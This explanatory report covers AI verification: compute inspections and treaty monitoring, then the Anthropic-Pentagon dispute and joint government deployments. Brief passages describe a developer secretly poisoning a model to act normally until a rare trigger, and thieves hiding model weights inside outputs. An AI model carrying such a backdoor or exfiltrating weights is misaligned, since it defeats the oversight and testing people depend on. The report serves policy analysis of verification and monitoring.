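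Secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer that run agreed software and release only agreed results, offer more protection. They can keep the model secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer, which would be especially useful for classified tests. CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, have worked on this kind of testing, which keeps both sides' data private. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues thought such tools still needed to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves also required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

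An enclave also gives the evaluator less flexibility, because she has to decide what to calculate before seeing the data and may struggle to find out why a result looks odd. The METR and Redwood investigators kept finding new questions as they read, so an enclave would have suited them badly. It would work better for a fixed question, such as what share of last month's agent traffic passed through a monitor. Even then, the enclave would accept a false log, so somebody would still have to check where the log came from.

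## What could inspections of data centres verify between states?

No state appears to have let a rival inspect its AI data centres. Details of how such inspections might work come from proposals, a few draft treaties and some small prototypes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by American and Chinese scholars among others, concluded that finding arrangements the United States and China could both accept would take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. The two governments have agreed to a dialogue on AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes such talks as vulnerable to concerns about access and verification.

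The closest existing practice is in export control, where inspectors visit imported chips to check whether they are where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such visits as an established method. It also suggests using export checks to try out techniques for later AI agreements. But a buyer gets no right to inspect the seller's data centres in return.

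### Why data centres?

Nobody can count the copies of a model, because its weights are a file that anyone with access can duplicate. Training a leading model is harder to conceal, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings with a very large power supply.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculated that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of nuclear equipment that suppliers control.

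This reasoning assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from more computing power. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if training methods improved a great deal or developers learned to spread a training run over many sites.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and only one would require states to gather their chips into monitored facilities.

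### Finding the sites

If two states agree not to carry out training runs above a certain size and give each other lists of their AI data centres, inspectors first have to determine whether the lists are complete.

Satellites can already photograph the construction of very large sites. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found that commercial announcements did not always match the activity visible on the ground. But according to Scher and Thiergart, a satellite is unlikely to show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary servers. It may not even distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, though the cooling equipment can help. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction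 house AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if inspectors only needed to find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. To find smaller sites, they would track the chips instead. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory and track each sale. They estimate that a registry of the chips' owners and locations could be running in less than a year.

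The chips already in use are a bigger problem. There are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. Inspectors could track every new chip and still miss a cluster that a state assembled before tracking began.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors inside a declared site can check whether the declared chips are there by reading the identifiers on a random sample and comparing them with the registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits.

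The host could move chips elsewhere during those gaps, so inspectors could install cameras and watch the doors, as they did at some missile plants under START. Scher and Thiergart thought joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances would take less than two years to set up. Another option is to demand at short notice that the owner send back a particular chip, though nobody yet does this in export control.

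A chip could also help prove its location. Servers around the world would send it signals and time the replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use it to reply from a different machine. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would need two to four years of work, and they doubted that existing chips could keep their keys safe from a capable state.

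A count of declared chips could still mislead if the identifiers were false or the host moved chips between visits. Both problems seem manageable with enough inspectors and cameras.

### Checking the declared computing time

A verifier can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Under "compute accounting", the operator registers every job and the hours it took, and the verifier checks whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a banned training run.

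The margin can be uncomfortably small. In this example and those below, each chip is assumed to perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about half the top speed of an Nvidia H100 in a common training format. A site with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are enough for about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so two months of unconfirmed chip-hours at this one site would be enough for a banned run.

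Power meters are an obvious way to check the accounts, since chips use more electricity when they work harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an older Nvidia chip, which suggest that power readings alone are a weak constraint on hidden computing but become considerably more useful if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports tests on a single newer chip, with a sensor that the operator could not touch. The researchers tried several ways of hiding training but did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, as a determined state presumably would. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a whole data centre, where some ordinary loads can look like training. None of these studies yet supports relying on power meters alone.

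Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit how chips communicate. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, while a model answering questions in text sends and receives much less data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside it. They would check the wiring and monitor it with cameras. Nobody would have to read the host's code, and the networking equipment would need only minor changes.

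The slow connections would make it hard to serve images and video, which require more data. New training methods might also need less communication. If the limit on training is low, a pod may be able to reach it alone, because 128 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about six months. Pods are therefore better for ruling out very large runs than for enforcing the stricter limit in the draft treaty.

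### Re-running recorded work

A more demanding check is to repeat some of the declared work and see whether the results match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a July 2026 working paper by Cankaya, describes how rival states might do this without revealing their secrets.

Devices called network taps record the data passing between machines. The host keeps the recordings and gives the verifier only their hashes, short strings that can identify a recording or a model's weights. The verifier later picks some recordings at random, and the host feeds them into an isolated computer, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the computations and reports only what the two sides have agreed to reveal. The host cannot substitute a different recording undetected, because its hash would not match.

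Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could fit taps to any AI data centre without waiting years for new chips. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related design that records fingerprints of the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. This design avoids relying on a processor that both sides trust, but it does not directly prevent covert work inside the cluster.

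Comparing the results is hard because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input. For example, chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found practical ways to estimate this normal variation. They aimed to catch thieves who smuggle out a model's weights inside its answers, but a treaty verifier would face the same problem. They tested their method on openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

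The verifier has to decide how much variation to tolerate, and even a clear mismatch could come from a faulty memory chip. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that would end by establishing whether the cause was error or malice. How to design this procedure is still an open problem, which he puts to his readers.

A successful re-run shows that a recorded job was genuine, but it can't rule out unrecorded jobs. Inspectors also need chip counts and meters that make such jobs difficult to run.

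### Interviewing staff

Interviews can test any of these claims, including the claim that there are no other sites. They need little new technology, and arms inspectors already use them. But people can lie, and a state can choose loyal staff or frighten the rest.

The size of the secret project matters a great deal. If it needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. For a project of 50 people it is only 39%. It is also 39% for 500 people if pressure from the state cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. (These are illustrative figures, and colleagues' decisions are rarely independent.)

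A treaty can try to encourage whistleblowers to come forward. *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would oblige states to offer them and their families safe transit and either asylum or humanitarian protection. A researcher in a closely guarded facility would still have to reach someone outside it.

### Can physical access replace missing tools?

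When Scher and Thiergart published their survey in November 2024, the vast majority of the methods in it needed years of research. They estimated that a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip would take up to two years to design and test, and about another year to mass-produce and fit. Equally secure features inside the AI chips might take three to five years, and replacing a large share of the world's chips would take more than a year after that.

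Scher and Thiergart remained hopeful because physical access can often substitute for these tools. This is convincing for the wiring between pods and for chip locations, since an inspector who can read a serial number doesn't need the chip to report where it is. It is less convincing for what the chips are computing, which an inspector can't see by looking at a rack. She would need to read the host's code or install devices in its network, and a government may find either much harder to accept than a visit. Access also can't make up for weaknesses in model testing, which Scher and Thiergart describe as a science in its early stages.

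Cankaya assumes that physical security, in the form of guards or cameras, will also be necessary for the foreseeable future. In his design, inspectors or their equipment continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the outer perimeter. They also check for suspicious radio or sound signals that might carry data out. Seals, sensors and other components get random checks. The host might insist that each inspection team include people from different backgrounds who monitor one another.

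Some of this equipment now exists as prototypes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo says it is building a pilot system for re-running work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed that the start-up Lucid Computing is setting up in a government-funded research institute. Lucid will fit two servers with equipment to check where computing happens, how the operator uses it and which model is loaded. The institute will choose how to attack the system without consulting Lucid, and will publish the results even if they are embarrassing.

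That is a much better test than a company's demonstration of its own product, but it involves only 16 H100 chips, which happens to be the number that the draft treaty would let anybody run without monitoring. Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% underestimate could conceal the work of 10,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two days.

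Lucid also reports Amodo's review of the field, which found that the algorithms have made significant progress, but physical security, audits, the secure installation of taps and the security of the computers that would re-run the work are all behind schedule. The review also found that nobody had begun testing a re-running system by attacking it. Even having trustworthy people and equipment in the building therefore needs a good deal of preparation.

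### Six layers that fail in different ways

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest combining six methods, in the hope that one will catch a violation that another misses. They drew on existing research, their own analysis and interviews with 18 experts. Most of them are at the RAND research institute, and their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed when they released it.

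Verification can be divided into four tasks. For declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that the host produced its models and their outputs as it claimed, and that those models have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to account for all the work at known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones.

| Layer | What it would do | Main strength | Main weakness |
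|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips log their own activity | The most detailed view of what chips do | Rivals may distrust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data exchanged between chips with the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared, reproducible work adds up to the expected total | Possible to add to existing chips | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for analysis |
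| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a private way to report violations | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | One state may be able to do it alone | Adversarial; hard for third parties to check |

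The layers cover some of one another's gaps. A tap shows what data passed between machines, while a power meter can reveal computation whose data never passed through the tap. A rival that suspects the manufacturer of tampering with a chip's security features can check the chip with a device it built itself. A technician may know about a second building that no monitoring device is connected to.

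Several layers of verification can fail for the same reason. Taps and meters work only where somebody has installed them, so a hidden data centre would escape both. Baker and colleagues intend a complete version of each layer to cover hidden sites too, but none of the technical layers is close to complete. For now, finding such a site depends mostly on staff, spies and records of chip sales.

The three layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A state could probably evade the other three until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers need a way to show from intercepted data that a cluster did only the declared work, tests that recognise code written to deceive a partial re-run, better predictions of how much power a given job should use, and enclosures that reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues judged that there is a plausible approach to every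 difficulty they identified, which is encouraging, but few people have yet tried to break these designs.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommended setting up an incomplete system early, with legal powers that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. This seems sensible because the layers have developed unevenly. For example, a first agreement could include chip counts and protection for whistleblowers, and give each side the right to add taps when they are ready.

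### A draft treaty with two sets of inspectors

Scher and colleagues propose one version of a full agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Both limits are low by today's standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

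Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would first rely on continuing physical access, then increasingly on secure features in the chips as these became available. To look for hidden sites, the coalition would combine intelligence, supply records, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. *Article X* would let the treaty's inspection body demand access to a suspected site if it had credible information, and any member could ask it to do so.

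The coalition would have its own technical body, but the United States and China would also verify compliance independently, so neither would have to accept an international official's word about its main rival. Past agreements suggest they would want this. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, and in 53% of those in agreements with more members. The drawback is that each state would admit its rival's own officers, who are likely to report anything useful they see.

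Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also say it would end the United States' lead in AI, impose losses on industry and risk leaking secrets. They still consider the treaty worthwhile because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

The people and companies behind these proposals all have reasons to hope that verification will work. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Cankaya's working paper comes from the same institute, and Amodo and Lucid build verification equipment. They are fairly open about the gaps, but a test by sceptics would be more convincing.

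### Hidden chips, smaller runs and better methods

The draft treaty's small 16-chip exemption illustrates the problem of dispersed training. Sixteen H100s would take almost four years to reach 10^24 operations, so one exempt group poses little threat to that limit, though it could pass the 10^22 monitoring limit in about two weeks. One hundred such groups, linked over the internet without losing any efficiency, could reach 10^24 in two weeks. If they lost half their efficiency, it would take a month.

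Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller sites, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, or by watching for unusual traffic between them. Either measure would also cover more businesses and universities that have nothing to hide, possibly far more than inspectors can visit.

Better training methods cause a different problem, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose the computing needed falls by two-thirds every year. A model that took 4 × 10^24 operations to train would take about 4.4 × 10^23 two years later, less than half the treaty's limit. The agreement could gradually stop restricting what it was meant to restrict, even if every inspection were accurate and every declaration complete.

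The draft treaty allows governments to lower the limits, but they would then have to monitor more and more chips, including some they had previously exempted. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better methods.

Uppsala University (2026) reports that inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would lose staff to the companies it inspected unless it paid unusually well. Chemical inspectors still largely follow rules from 1997, but an AI inspectorate would have to revise its procedures continually because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

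### Secrets and unequal burdens

The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control also applies to AI. Re-running a training job requires loading the host's code and data into a computer, and Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Sealed computers that report only an agreed result are the best answer so far, like the chemical instruments that detect only banned substances. But War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. Better analysis of a data centre's records would catch more cheating, but it could also reveal more about how the host trains its models. Restricting what inspectors may learn leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more intrusive inspections. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections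 a year to support a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and no expert could have calculated the right number.

It may be just as hard to agree on how to divide the burden fairly. Suppose one state has 100 large AI sites and the other has 20. If each must accept ten visits a year, inspectors see half the smaller state's sites but only a tenth of the larger state's. If each must open a tenth of its sites, the larger state receives ten visits and the smaller one two. The first rule leaves more of the larger state's work unchecked than the smaller state's, while the second exposes more of the larger state's secrets. The Vienna Document used a version of the second rule, but the states that signed it were not trying to protect a lead in a new technology.

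The state that is ahead also has less reason to join. *Proving the Negative* points out that if a large lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leader would want to conceal its progress and only the laggard would welcome monitoring. It considers an agreement more plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. The two might then agree only to declare their largest training runs in advance, which would give each some warning without either having to stop. As an incentive to join, Belfield suggests letting only states that accept inspection import advanced chips. This might work on countries that buy their chips, but much less well on a great power that makes its own.

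### What inspectors could check

If governments let them in, inspectors could already verify the number of chips at a declared site and check whether the wiring prevents those chips from joining a very large training run. With better taps and meters, they should also be able to detect a big gap between the computing a state declares and what its known data centres do. Governments could base an agreement on these checks.

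The purpose of the computing is much harder to establish. A model trained to find weaknesses in software could help a government repair its own systems or attack someone else's. Re-running the training could show which data the developers used, but not what the government intended to do with the model.

States could verify a model's capabilities only in part. A sealed computer could run agreed tests on the exact model, which would prevent the host from substituting a weaker one, but a low score would be as hard to interpret as in any other test. Baker and colleagues add that even perfectly verified compliance with a rule, such as a maximum score, may not reduce the danger the rule was meant to address.

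Research ideas are the hardest thing to check. A researcher could develop a better training method on a handful of unmonitored chips and keep the important part in her head. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their proposed ban on such research. The treaty's protection against methods that need less computing power would therefore depend on whether scientists are willing to report their own colleagues or government.

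## What do joint deployments reveal to each side?

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre can't tell what a government does with the models that run on them, and a company that supplies a model can't necessarily tell either. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, but Anthropic can't see the prompts that the Pentagon gives Claude. The Pentagon sees what the model does but learns very little from it about what happens inside Anthropic.

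These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. Much of the technical evidence is a statement by an Anthropic executive, but the government mostly didn't challenge it, though it had good reason to.

### Months of ordinary work

In a joint deployment, staff give the model whatever work they have, rather than tasks that testers chose in advance, and over months this makes rare failures much easier to find. Suppose a model gets one ordinary request in 10,000 badly wrong. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure. An agency that makes 100,000 requests a month would encounter about ten in the first month.

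Somebody still has to notice the failures that occur in a joint deployment. A refusal is obvious at once, but a fluent, wrong translation may go into a report unnoticed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could do its work. A tester with a general set of questions could easily have missed the problem.

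Months of use also provide evidence about one fixed version of a model. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't alter the model or shut it down, and the model doesn't change by itself. Until the Pentagon installs a replacement, its users can be sure they're using the same version, which remote testers can't.

A model's good record at summarising documents is weak evidence of how it would choose targets. It is no evidence of how well Anthropic guards its model weights or what its unreleased models do inside the company.

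The developer sees even less. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitoring can't block anything. Officials with access to the scores could use them to look for staff who break the agreed limits. Anthropic has to rely on the government to tell it whether staff are keeping to those limits.

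### A nuclear classifier built without sharing secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic worked together while each kept most of its secrets. In April 2024, the agency's experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later did the same with a newer model. Anthropic needed the help because nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to assess the risks alone, according to a company statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

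The next step was a classifier to distinguish, say, a student's questions about reactors from an attempt to design a weapon. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and the agency checked its labels, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. An official could correct a wrong label without explaining the classified reason for the correction.

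Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. On 300 prompts that would be 12 mistakes, and it matters a lot whether they were missed dangers or false alarms. Suppose half the prompts were harmless. If all 12 mistakes were missed dangers, the classifier caught 92% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. If all 12 were false alarms, it wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless prompts, and at that rate it would flag 80,000 of every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

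Running the classifier on real traffic, as Anthropic now does, provides better evidence about false alarms, because staff can read the flagged conversations and count the harmless ones. Misses are much harder to count. If dangerous conversations are rare, staff would have to read a very large number of unflagged ones to find a single miss, and these are the private conversations that the artificial prompts were meant to protect. So Anthropic's report of good early results probably means that the classifier flags few harmless conversations, but it is weaker evidence that few dangerous ones get through.

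Anthropic planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. But in early March 2026, the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The court's account doesn't identify the projects. Anthropic could presumably keep running a classifier it already had, but it would struggle to update the list of warning signs without the people who know which ones matter.

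### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

The stop-work orders followed from a contract dispute unrelated to nuclear safeguards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the military some uses that were closed to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, while discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

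Anthropic saw the two limits as a matter of what its product could safely do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

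The Pentagon thought the same limits gave a private company a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If he remembered the meeting correctly, the worry was reasonable, because the military might have to wait for the company's approval during an attack.

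Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He didn't explain whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the job was wrong. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. The Pentagon treated the executive's question as a reason for distrust, but asking a contractor is one of the few ways a developer that can't see any prompts can find out whether a customer is keeping to the agreed limits.

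Neither limit had any technical enforcement behind it. Had the Pentagon signed, Anthropic would have held a promise that only the Pentagon could check.

### The designation

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security by sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

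Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for that ban. Formal designations under two laws followed on March 3. The next day Michael, who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

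The Pentagon's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it could do neither, the government argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Testing is less able to rule this out, because a saboteur could train a model to behave normally until it encountered a rare trigger. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed from other developers only in whether officials trusted it.

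The Pentagon's side has a better argument, which doesn't assume sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, points to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will work. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier. The Pentagon was always free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

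### Two courts, two laws

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every issue. She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

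Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged the other designation. The federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend it, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

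The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

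The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies may still use it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

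Anthropic's argument about the law's reach seems right for AI. Developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so most commercial models appear to fit the majority's definition of manipulation. A designation isn't automatic, because the Pentagon must also find it necessary for national security. But a company that tells the government what its model will refuse is now handing over evidence the government could use to exclude it.

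### Early access to cyber models

On April 7, five weeks after the designations, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials from several agencies before giving the model to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos. If so, one part of the Defense Department was adopting an Anthropic model while the department was trying to stop doing business with the company. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber model.

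These programmes can produce unusually good evidence of what a model can do. A partner runs the model on its own software, and when the model reports a flaw, the partner's engineers can reproduce and fix it. Because the software is real, the evidence doesn't depend on how realistic a simulated network was.

How much the model missed is harder to establish, though a second search helps. Suppose the model finds 40 flaws in a program and a separate team finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The team found half of the model's flaws, so if it also found about half of all the flaws, there are roughly 60 in total and 10 that nobody has found. (These are illustrative figures, and the estimate is probably too low, because both searches tend to find the easy flaws.)

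The choice of partners determines who sees what a joint deployment reveals. In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the organisations on their partner lists. One of the two said the approvals would come through Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays both accounts but clearly presents the sources' account as the true one.

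The two accounts can be reconciled. Approving a list of partners is different from approving a release, and under the June executive order developers and the government already choose trusted partners together. An official could honestly call that voluntary, while a company that had just seen the government suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might honestly experience it as an order. It would help to know whether either developer has ever added a partner over an official's objection, and what happened next.

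If the sources are right, the evidence from these programmes becomes less independent. A power company that needs official goodwill to keep its access has a reason to keep quiet about a model the government likes, or about a flaw an intelligence agency would prefer to leave unpatched.

### Customer, tester and regulator

The US government buys AI models, tests them and can punish their developers. Sometimes one office does more than one of these jobs. The NSA's director sets the threshold for covered frontier models, and his agency reportedly uses one of the leading cyber models. At the Pentagon, Michael negotiated with Anthropic and also wrote the four-page risk assessment that justified excluding the company.

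The department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations had passed the task to his office, but Lin found no evidence that the department had amended the rule. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. An official with no part in the negotiations might have reached the same conclusion, which would then have been some evidence about Anthropic, but Michael's conclusion could just as well reflect his frustration with the talks.

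CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, is only slightly less exposed to these pressures, since Commerce offices also removed Anthropic's products in March after the president's order.

Dependence can weaken scrutiny because finding fault with a model is disruptive for an agency that has built its work around it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude even after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. If the danger had been real and urgent, the Pentagon would have relied for up to half a year on a product it believed an enemy might control.

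Developers become dependent too. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company with that much at stake may hesitate to tell a customer that its model isn't good enough for a job. Amodei did warn the Pentagon of this about autonomous weapons, and a tester should want such warnings. The Pentagon could have checked his claim, since it already evaluates each new Claude model before use. At the February meeting, Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

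The case for close involvement is that officials can't judge a technology they have never used. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test new models with prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those from earlier models and people. Staff who then use the model every day learn what its mistakes look like. CAISI would struggle to get that experience from tests alone.

A large customer can also require what a voluntary tester can only request, such as prompt incident reports or access to logs, and it can switch to a competitor if the developer refuses. A bill before Congress would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents.

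Both arguments are sound, but in 2026 the Pentagon used its leverage to get limits removed, and there is little sign that it also asked for more information about the model. Buying power improves scrutiny only when the buyer wants it. Agencies could keep the expertise and reduce the conflict of interest by having their testers report to someone who doesn't need the product, and by keeping contract negotiators out of risk assessments. The Pentagon's regulations already assigned risk assessments to someone other than the negotiators.

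## How do the parties read each other's intentions?

When an Anthropic executive asked about the military's use of Claude, Pentagon officials took the question as grounds for distrust. Offers and refusals of access invite similar suspicion, because each party can see what the other did but has to guess why. These guesses matter a good deal because a visit that finds nothing only slightly changes what a government already believed about its host.

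### Signals and what they cost

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) divides the evidence that states have about one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture with an understood meaning, such as a promise or an invitation, and a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers believe is closely tied to what a state can do or intends to do, so it is harder to fake. A developer's statement that it welcomes scrutiny is a signal, while its monitoring logs from months before anyone planned a visit are closer to an index. Jervis warned that states also manipulate indices once they know what the other side is watching.

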